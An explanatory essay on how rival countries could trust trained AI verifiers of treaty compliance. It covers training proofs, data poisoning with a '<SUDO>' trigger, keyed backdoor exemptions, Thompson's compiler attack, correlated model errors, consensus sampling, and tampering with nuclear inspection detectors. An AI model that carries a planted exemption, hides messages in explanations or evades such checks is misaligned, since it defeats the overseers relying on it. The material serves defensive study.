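For language models, proving the training still takes too much computation to be practical. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) handled models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the existing model and trains small added tables. For the slowest of their models, proving one step on a single example took about four minutes,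 and the commitments took another nine. If both recur at every step, 10,000 examples would take about three months. The proof also doesn't cover how the frozen model was trained, so B would have to trust whoever trained it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the heavy computation of proving the training by proving a finished model's test score instead. The builder commits to the model, the auditor then picks some texts, and the builder proves what score the model gets on them. The paper estimates a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model by adding up separate measurements of the main operations. This method would stop the builder from showing the auditor one model and using another. But it still tests the model only on inputs the auditor chose, and no such test finds a keyed exemption.

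### Repeating the training

B could skip the proof and train the verifier again from the same code, data and seed. If the result matches A's file bit for bit, A has not edited the weights. B could then use its own copy, but if A and B have agreed to share one verifier, the match is still useful because it also assures A that B has not edited the weights. Retraining a small verifier of log lines takes little compute.

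Graphics chips do not all give the same answer to the same sum, because they add in different orders and round the intermediate results. The common 16-bit format, for example, cannot represent 65,503 and rounds it to 65,504. A chip that calculates (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gets 1, but one that calculates 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) rounds the bracket to −65,504 and gets 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation that yields 0 on one Nvidia chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Over a long training run, such differences can grow until the two sets of weights no longer agree.

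B could accept small differences, but then A could hide its changes among them. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite attacks that forged the results of such approximate comparisons. Their method makes the match exact instead. The builder and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and round regularly, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally two chips' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the builder records which way it rounded the doubtful cases and the auditor rounds them the same way. This worked across three types of Nvidia chip for networks of 23 million and 117 million weights (the larger was the language model GPT-2). The drawback is the storage needed for the records.

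Arun and colleagues force every chip to add in the same order, which makes training a language model with a billion weights take about 60% longer. Most of the team works for Gensyn, a company that wants to pool many people's untrusted chips for machine learning. They also provide a way to settle disputes, which would suit A and B. Suppose both countries run the training and get different results. A neutral referee asks each for hashes of its weights at, say, 20 points along the way and finds the first point where they differ. The countries rerun the stretch leading up to that point, giving hashes at 20 points within it, and repeat this until they have isolated one step, and then one operation within that step. The referee carries out that operation to see who was wrong. With 20 points a round, the countries repeat less than 6% of the training. The method guarantees the right result if at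 least one of them is honest.

*Hawkeye* requires no change to the original calculation. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's chips round and in what order they add, then wrote a program that reproduces the chips' multiplications on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' bit for bit, even for tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, as long as the auditor knew which chip did the calculation. Repeating an entire training run this way would be slow, but B could check a random selection of steps. B could use a processor that A had nothing to do with, which would also address the possibility that A's chips miscalculate on purpose.

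Another option is to train inside sealed hardware that certifies which program ran, but this has a weaker foundation. Srivastava and colleagues note that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one chip.

### Honest training on poisoned data

A can put the exemption in the data without tampering with the code, the random numbers or the weights. The training program then learns the exemption by running correctly, so both a proof and an exact repetition of the training will confirm the result.

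A small number of poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was for the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

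A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the researchers had expected it to need more poisoned documents if the *share* of bad data determined success. For that model, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or for backdoors subtler than producing gibberish. An exemption that reverses a judgement is closer to those subtler backdoors.

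If the clean documents are roughly as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on about 155 million of them. Even if B read 10,000 training documents at random, it would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Log lines are easier to check. To teach the verifier an exemption directly, A has to include forbidden jobs labeled "no violation". If the rule is about size, B can recalculate every label from the line itself. If it is about the rhythm of the power readings, the two countries could run sample jobs together at a neutral site and label each one according to what they ran. For source code and conversations, someone would have to judge every example, which is the work the verifier is meant to take over.

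A might want to train on its own real logs without showing them to B. A zero-knowledge proof would allow this, but B then couldn't check the logs for poison. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from another lecture in the MIT course, discusses *secure computation*, in which two parties train a model together without seeing each other's data. This method can force both parties to follow the procedure, but it can't stop either from entering false data.

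B still gains something by ruling out other kinds of tampering. Kaneko's experiments suggest that poisoned examples can't teach a model a rule as intricate as a signature check. If A can tamper only with the data, A has to use a trigger that a model can learn from examples, and existing detectors sometimes find such triggers.

### Thompson's compiler

B may have read every line of the training code, but a *compiler* translates that code into machine instructions before chips run it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could insert a backdoor without leaving a trace in any source code.

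First, he changed the compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the program that checks users' logins. Anyone who read the compiler's code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the readable code, and anyone who translated the clean code with the existing compiler would still get a rigged compiler. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

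A could supply B with a compiler that adds something to every training program. David A. Wheeler developed a check for this called *diverse double-compiling*, which he presented in 2005 and, in full, in his 2009 doctoral thesis. B needs the suspect compiler's readable code and a second compiler from an unrelated source. B first translates the readable code with the second compiler. The result, X, should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine instructions will differ because a different compiler produced them. B then uses X to translate the same readable code again. If the suspect compiler does only what its readable code specifies, this second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, because equivalent compilers have translated the same code. A difference means that the suspect compiler contains something its readable code does not explain, or that there was some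 harmless variation, such as a time stamp.

The second compiler can have flaws as long as it doesn't contain the same trick, so A would have had to tamper with both. Wheeler's method has two limits that also apply to repeated training. The process has to give identical results every time, and a match shows only that the product corresponds to its source. If the source contains a backdoor, both results will contain it and still match. People can read a compiler's source code to look for a backdoor, but the "source" of a trained verifier includes its training data, which may be far too large to read.

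### A verifier that people can read

For some rules, the countries could avoid most of these problems by writing the verifier themselves instead of training it. A program that multiplies chips by hours and compares the product with the agreed limit takes a few lines, which both sides can read. Each country would still want to compile it and compare the results.

A single decision tree is a possible compromise. If each verdict takes five questions, the tree contains at most 31, and an inspector could go through them in an afternoon. The 100 trees in Melissaris and colleagues' test could contain up to 3,100 questions, and hardly anyone could follow how their effects add up.

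Learned parts can still help where readable code can check their answers. Suppose the countries publish a typical power curve for each permitted kind of work. A trained model picks the kind that seems to fit a job's readings. A short program then compares the readings with that kind's curve and passes the job only if they match. If A has rigged the model, the most the model can do is pick a curve that doesn't match, which sends the job to a human inspector. A trigger can't get a forbidden job through unless the job's readings resemble permitted work, and such a job could also pass with an unrigged model.

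If the list of curves is short, the program could try them all without a model. The arrangement is more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a piece of software never sends data to a certain place. An untrusted AI system could search for the proof, and a small program that both countries had read could check each step. If the AI system found no proof, the software wouldn't pass.

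This approach covers only rules that people can state exactly. Nobody has written a readable program that decides whether a conversation served a banned purpose or whether a research document describes forbidden work. A trained model could point to suspicious passages for people to check, but no short program can confirm that the model has missed nothing. A could also read the code to learn exactly where the limits are and plan jobs that stay just inside them. Scher and Thiergart would hide their classifier for that reason. If an agreement used readable code for job sizes and a trained model for documents, A would have a reason to move its violations into work that only the documents reveal.

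## Do several independently built verifiers solve the problem?

A short readable program can't judge documents or conversations, so A and B still need trained verifiers for those. Each country could build its own, and both verifiers could be run on the same records. An exemption that A hid in its verifier would have no effect on B's.

Engineers have tried the same idea against ordinary software faults since the late 1970s. In *N-version programming*, N teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and another program compares the outputs. Two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs' outputs differed.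 N versions cost about N times as much as one, so engineers used the method mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

How much several verifiers help depends on whether they fail on different inputs. Suppose two verifiers each miss 5% of violations. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of violations. If the second misses 60% of what the first misses, both miss 3% of violations, so the second catches only two-fifths of the first one's misses.

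### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine the specification for a simple anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student wrote a version, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

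Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson expressed it in standard deviations:

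z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here K is the number of joint failures (1,255), n is the number of tests (one million), and P is the probability, under independence, that more than one program fails on a given input. A value above 2.33 would reject independence with 99% confidence, and the observed value was 100.51. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. The common faults they analysed all appeared at both universities, so shared teachers don't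 explain them.

### The defenders' reply

The method's best-known advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected. They said the experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise instead of a disciplined development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. In a UCLA study of flight-control software, six teams had used six programming languages and removed 82 faults before acceptance, only two of which were identical.

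Knight and Leveson answered these objections around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the UCLA study had counted matching faults but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as theirs. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on that team. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the NASA result is hard for their critics to dismiss.

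Mark Joseph, another of the former students, objected that wrong versions win a vote only if their wrong outputs match, which is less likely when the output is a long list of numbers. This objection has some force for ordinary software, but a verifier has only two possible verdicts, so two verifiers that are both wrong about an input always agree.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of about 17. By their figures, an average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and a majority of an average group of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been several hundred.

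### Why teams that never meet fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that needs no contact between the teams. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on input x. Two separate teams both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

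P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In every other case the teams fail together more often than p², even though neither has influenced the other.

Suppose one violation in twelve is hard, and each team's verifier misses 60% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each verifier then misses 0.6/12 = 5% of all violations, and two verifiers both miss 0.36/12 = 3%. These are the same figures as in the earlier example, even though these teams worked in complete isolation.

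Three verifiers may even do worse than one if the majority decides. At least two of the three miss a hard violation about 65% of the time, so a majority vote misses 5.4% of all violations, compared with 5% for a single verifier. Faulty versions can outvote a correct one, so Eckhardt and Lee worked out a condition for when several versions beat one. If one alarm is enough, the three verifiers miss only 1.8% of all violations.

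Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods. An input may be hard for one method and easy for the other, so each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If A's method misses one twelfth of the violations and B's misses a different twelfth, they never miss the same one, which is better than if their misses were independent. So A and B would gain more from building different kinds of verifier, such as a decision tree on each job's totals and a network on how the power readings vary over time, than from independently building two similar ones.

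Debugging can undo some of the benefit of building verifiers independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If A and B corrected their verifiers against the same set of seeded violations, both verifiers would probably miss whatever the set left out. Each should keep some of its tests private.

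In a later review, *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that diversity brings some gain, that the size of the gain is disputed, and that an assumption of independence is indefensible. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail. Independence is easier to test for A and B because verifiers fail much more often. Out of 3,000 seeded violations, two independent verifiers with 5% miss rates would both miss seven or eight, while the pair in the example would both miss about 90, a difference that ordinary testing can easily detect.

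### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Verifiers that read documents would probably be built on large language models, which companies train on much the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have given 13% and 33%.

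The 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. B can't infer from it how often the second model errs when the first does. With yes-or-no verdicts, this measure would always be 100%, because each question has only one wrong answer.

Another test by Kim and colleagues is closer to an inspector's work. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together perfectly. Part of this correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings, which would look like errors shared by every model.

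Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. This is a problem for A and B because both would want the best model they could get.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often because both are usually right, so the measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible difference. For the two verifiers that each miss 5% of violations, including 3% that both miss, the observed agreement is 96% and the expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Their similarity is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about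 0.58, compared with 0 for unrelated verifiers.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for the marked models' actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67% of the time. If A's researchers write their reports with one language model and B's verifier is based on a related one, the verifier may accept the reports too readily for the same reason.

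Both studies used models that are now at least a generation old, and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures won't carry over to a treaty verifier. The trend is still worrying, because if it has continued, choosing a different supplier now gives less independence than it did then.

### A's key does not open B's verifier

Shared blind spots arise by accident and affect several verifiers at once, whereas a keyed exemption is deliberate and affects only one, as long as the builders don't cooperate. Suppose A and B each build a verifier, both verifiers read A's logs, and one alarm is enough to start an inquiry. If A signs the log line of an oversized job, A's verifier passes it. B's verifier has no signature check, so it still flags the line with its usual probability of 95%. B is then protected only by its own verifier, which misses 5% of such lines, while two honest verifiers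 would together have missed between 0.25% and 3%.

A's verifier then gives no protection against a determined A. It is still worth having if both verifiers also read B's logs, because it protects A against an exemption that B has planted in its own verifier.

This arrangement requires each country to let the other's software read its logs. Sealed computers and one-word answers limit what the software could leak, but B could still build a verifier that flags any job its intelligence service would like to know about, and each alarm would open that job to inspection. B needs no trigger for this because it designs the verifier itself. A could test B's verifier on honest log lines beforehand, and it would notice if inspections kept finding nothing. But a few false alarms a year, on jobs B wanted to inspect, would look like ordinary error.

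Using several verifiers also adds false alarms, even if none has a backdoor. If three verifiers each wrongly flag 2% of compliant jobs, independently of one another, at least one raises an alarm on 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of those jobs. A facility with 10,000 compliant jobs a month would face about 590 inquiries, instead of 200 with one verifier. If the verifiers tend to wrongly flag the same jobs, the number is smaller, so correlated errors are an advantage here.

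### Any alarm, majority or unanimity

With two verifiers, the countries can treat one alarm as enough or require both. A third verifier, built by country C, allows a majority vote. Salako and Strigini (2013) distinguish voted systems from "1-out-of-N" systems, which work correctly if at least one channel does. The any-alarm rule is a 1-out-of-N system, since one working verifier is enough to catch a violation. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe nuclear plants that use this rule. Each protection channel reads the plant's data separately, and any one can shut the reactor down, because an unnecessary shutdown is far less serious than a missed emergency.

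The table gives the chance of a wrong outcome if each honest verifier misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant jobs, assuming their errors are independent. A dishonest builder's verifier either passes every violation that carries the builder's mark or flags every job the builder wants to expose.

| | Any one alarm counts | Two of three must flag | All three must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
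| **A violation passes** | | | |
| All builders honest | 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% |
| One builder planted an exemption | 0.25% | 10% | 100% |
| Two builders colluded on an exemption | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| **A compliant job is flagged** | | | |
| All builders honest | 5.9% | 0.1% | 0.0008% |
| One builder makes false accusations | 100% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Two builders colluded on false accusations | 100% | 100% | 2% |

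If one verifier's alarm is enough to flag a violation, the system resists backdoors that exempt violations as long as one competent builder is honest. Requiring all verifiers to agree gives the same protection against false accusations. A majority vote among three verifiers withstands one dishonest builder in either direction, but if that builder's verifier is rigged to miss a violation, both others have to catch it, and their ordinary misses let 10% of such violations through.

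Correlated errors change some of these figures a lot. If the two honest verifiers share the hard cases in the earlier example, one planted exemption under the any-alarm rule lets 3% of marked violations pass instead of 0.25%. The worst entries stay the same because they depend only on which verifiers are dishonest.

Since no rule does well in every row, the parties could use different rules at different stages. A single alarm would be enough to have a sealed computer or a small committee re-examine the job, and only a confirmed violation would lead to an accusation. False alarms would then reduce A's privacy somewhat, but an alarm from B's verifier alone would not be grounds for accusing A of cheating. How much A would risk at these odds also depends on the penalty.

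Finding an honest C is a practical problem, as Crypto AG's customers found out. If A secretly controls C, the collusion rows apply even though B believes the three builders are independent. Under the any-alarm rule, B could still rely on its own verifier, so it would lose less than under the other two rules.

### One backdoor in three verifiers

The collusion rows can also apply to builders who have not conspired. Training a large language model from scratch takes so much money and computing power that A, B and C might all adapt the same public model to the inspection job. If its publisher had put a signature check into the weights, ordinary further training would probably leave the check in place in all three verifiers. They would all pass a marked document, and the any-alarm rule would fail along with the other rules. Shared training software or a shared compiler could also introduce a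 common backdoor.

Poisoning shared training text is a weaker way to backdoor all three verifiers, but more people can do it. Anyone can publish poisoned pages on the web, where all three builders may collect them, and Souly, Rando and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. The trigger would probably have to be simpler than a signature, so a detector might find it. Nobody has to be party to an agreement, and A could poison the text without building a verifier.

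The parties may not know that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but knew of no public statement linking the two. The figure was 97% for two models that Meta had openly built from the same base. B could run a similar check by comparing which seeded violations the verifiers miss. A large overlap would be a reason to ask whether the verifiers share an ancestor, but a small one wouldn't rule out a shared backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't affect how a verifier judges the lines that B can write.

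Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways in which every copy could fail at once and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on separate teams to produce different designs. An agreement could do the same by requiring each builder to declare its base model, data sources and software, and by refusing to accept two verifiers that share any of these. Builders of small verifiers for log lines could comply easily, because those verifiers need no base model. For verifiers of documents, the number of independent base models would limit how many verifiers were worth having.

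### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine models that generate text or images when some of them may be malicious. Zamir also co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper. The method is meant to guard against outputs with a hidden message or a planted security flaw that nobody can recognise by examining the output. It uses the probability that each model gives the output.

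The parties have k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. They also set a limit of R attempts. In each attempt, the procedure picks one model at random, lets it produce an output, and asks all k models how likely they were to produce the same one. It accepts the output with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

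If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give an ordinary output similar probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the procedure accepts it about 95% of the time (0.0105/0.011). If the malicious model gives a backdoored output a probability of 0.3 and the safe models each give it 0.0001, the procedure accepts it about 0.1% of the time.

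Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of harmful outputs,

P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

where a model's risk is its own chance of producing a harmful output. The proof multiplies two numbers. In one attempt, the chance of proposing an output is the average of all k probabilities, and the chance of accepting it is the ratio above. The average of all k cancels, which leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over the s safe models, whatever the malicious ones do, and R attempts can multiply the risk by at most R. The bound doesn't require independent errors or a definition of "harmful". To get a backdoored output past it, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models.

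In a small experiment, one of three image sources hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. The procedure never chose one of those pictures in 30 prompts. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four. The malicious source was easy to resist because it gave its chosen picture probability 1 and every other picture probability 0. With only 30 prompts, the results are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

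### Does the guarantee carry over to verdicts?

A verifier can be treated as a model with two possible outputs. Suppose that, for a marked violation, A's verifier gives "no violation" a probability of 1, and B's and C's verifiers give it 0. With k = 3 and s = 2, the two smallest probabilities for "no violation" are both 0, so the procedure never accepts that verdict. It proposes "violation" two-thirds of the time and accepts that proposal three-quarters of the time, so each attempt has an even chance of producing the right verdict. The procedure therefore works like a majority vote, except that about 3% of the time it still has no answer after five attempts.

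With s = 1, the procedure gives a verdict only if all three verifiers agree. If the parties treat no verdict as an alarm, the procedure is equivalent to the any-alarm rule. Kalai and colleagues note that for s = 1 a malicious model can force the procedure to give no answer, which here would let B raise false alarms.

So the guarantee carries over, but it is very weak. It is useful when safe models almost never produce the harmful output, as with one particular hidden message. When honest verifiers miss 5% of violations, the bound on missed violations with five attempts is 25%. The any-alarm rule gives a tighter bound without any sampling. If at least one honest verifier misses only 5%, the group misses at most 5%, however correlated the verifiers are.

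Consensus sampling would be more useful if the parties wanted inspectors to explain their verdicts, because a written explanation has room for a hidden message that carries A's secrets to B. According to Kalai and colleagues, malicious models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits to what an output reveals, where R is the number of attempts, so with three attempts the limit is two bits. The leaks add up over many explanations, though. Separately trained language models also rarely give the same long text similar probabilities, so the procedure would often produce no explanation.

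A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes ways to reduce these silences. In one version, when every attempt has failed, the procedure flips a coin and either stays silent or returns one of the rejected outputs. This may suit a chatbot, but it would be dangerous in a verifier. In the example with A's marked violation and a single attempt, the procedure would propose "no violation" a third of the time, reject it, and return it anyway half of those times. One marked violation in six would therefore pass, even though two of the three verifiers classified it as a violation with certainty.

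## How do nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment they cannot fully trust?

Running several verifiers protects B only if B can build a good one itself. Nuclear arms control has a harder version of this problem, in which two rivals must accept the same instrument and either may have tampered with it. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1990s.

The equipment is a radiation detector that would confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* explains that treaties such as New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dealt with missiles and bombers and did not cover large stockpiles of surplus warheads. Under a treaty on the warheads themselves, inspectors would have to know that the object entering the dismantling plant is a real warhead. Otherwise its owner could hand over a dummy and keep the plutonium.

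Measuring the object's radiation would settle the question, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays in characteristic patterns. But a detailed measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of each material in the warhead, details that nuclear states guard closely. The owner, called the *host*, therefore won't let the inspector see the measurement.

### Certification and authentication

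The host fears that the detector will store or transmit its secrets. *Certification* is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment does neither and is safe to use near nuclear weapons. The inspector fears that the host has altered the detector to accept dummies. *Authentication* is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the detector works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. These definitions come from *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which calls authentication an open problem.

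The host's certification of a detector and the inspector's authentication of it interfere with each other. To certify a detector, the host needs to examine it closely, perhaps without the inspector present, which gives the host an ideal opportunity to alter it. Under New START, inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and kept it in its own facility between uses. To authenticate the detector after a measurement, the inspector would want to take it home and open it, but by then it might contain data about a warhead.

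New START avoided most of the difficulty by measuring very little. Inspectors could only count neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain delivery systems carried no nuclear material. They authenticated the neutron counters by checking that the devices responded to a radioactive test source, and hardly examined the software.

### A green light and a hidden switch

For real warheads, engineers proposed the *information barrier*, a system that measures the object, analyses the data internally and shows only a pass or fail light, so the inspector learns one bit, as B does from a verifier.

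The barrier can judge an object in two ways. The *attribute* method checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium, but the parties must negotiate thresholds, which may themselves be sensitive. The *template* method compares the object with a stored measurement of a warhead that the inspector already believes to be real, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. That measurement is secret, so someone must store it safely.

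The information barrier hides the evidence that would expose a cheat. Because nobody sees the measurement, the host only has to turn on the green light, and a hidden switch could do that while leaving the detector accurate in every test. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), the absence of such backdoors "may never be satisfactorily proven" for electronic barriers.

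Vavrek and colleagues worked out one such attack. Suppose the host knows the inspection will take place on Friday between two and three o'clock. It alters the detector's software to count a random tenth of the gamma rays twice during that hour only. The host then presents a warhead from which it has removed a tenth of the gamma-emitting material, and the reading looks about right. After ten such warheads, the host has secretly kept about one warhead's worth of the material. The researchers replaced two functions in a widely used mathematics library that the measurement program calls and left the program itself unchanged, so a hash of its code would still have matched.

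### What the Trilateral and UK–Norway initiatives built

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed the main prototype inspection systems. American researchers built one for the Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It measured six attributes with a high-resolution gamma detector and a neutron detector. Four computers collected the data, and a fifth combined the results and communicated with the user. A successor needed only one computer for the measurements, but that computer ran Windows XP Embedded and other commercial software. The successor's information barrier was much simpler, with an 8-bit microcontroller and custom software.

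The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without developed a barrier together. Its first device could confirm the presence of cobalt-60, which stood in for weapon material. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The team published the circuit diagrams and software, but the 8-bit microcontroller that did the processing was a modern commercial chip, so both countries still had to trust its manufacturer.

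Kütt and Glaser conclude that no barrier has yet satisfied both sides. The host would have to allow measurements on secret objects, and the inspector would have to be highly confident in the result, which might mean examining the equipment afterwards. They attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. Most teams aimed for simplicity, but their systems relied on fairly complex hardware or software, and some parts contained additional microcontrollers running the manufacturer's secret code.

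### Opening three units out of ten

If the two sides design a detector together, each can study the plans for weaknesses. But they still have to check that the delivered device matches the plans, and taking it apart may ruin it. They can make many identical units, dismantle some chosen at random, and use one of the others.

Suppose the host supplies ten units and has altered one. The inspector picks three at random to take home and dismantle, which gives her a 30% chance of finding the altered one. If she finds nothing, she picks one of the remaining seven at random for the inspection. The host succeeds only if she picks the altered unit, which happens in 1/7 of those cases, or 10% overall.

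The host could alter more units, which makes it likelier that she uses one but also that she finds one:

| Units altered, out of ten | Chance that dismantling three exposes the host | Chance that the host escapes and the inspector uses an altered unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

The host does best by altering two units, which gives it about a one-in-eight chance of cheating successfully and a better than even chance of being caught. The inspector can make exposure more likely by dismantling more units, but a host that alters one unit in ten still has a 10% chance that the inspector uses it, and only a larger batch lowers that chance.

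These numbers hold only if the inspector's laboratory recognises every altered unit it opens. If it recognised only half of them, the host could alter five and succeed about 23% of the time.

The host can use the same method to certify equipment that the inspector supplies. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), Ezra Engel and Areg Danagoulian of MIT suggest that the inspector provide several copies. The host could take apart all but two, and the parties would use the remaining two interchangeably. The host has to dismantle the copies before the measurements, because it won't let a unit leave once it has been near a warhead.

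### Test sources, random settings and seals

Testing a detector on a source of known strength won't reveal a hidden switch, because the detector will still respond correctly. Vavrek and colleagues therefore test equipment under many unusual conditions. Before handing the detector to the host, the inspector runs it on a test source with a secret random sequence of settings, including the voltage, measurement time and clock. When the host returns it, she repeats the sequence and compares the results.

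Radioactive decay is random, so the results of the two runs never match exactly. For each of 1,024 energy channels, the researchers square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum, then average across channels. If the two runs differ only by chance, the average is about 1. Tampering raises it, and in their demonstration the method detected both types of tampering they tried. The method tests the whole system, including software libraries that a hash of the main program would miss.

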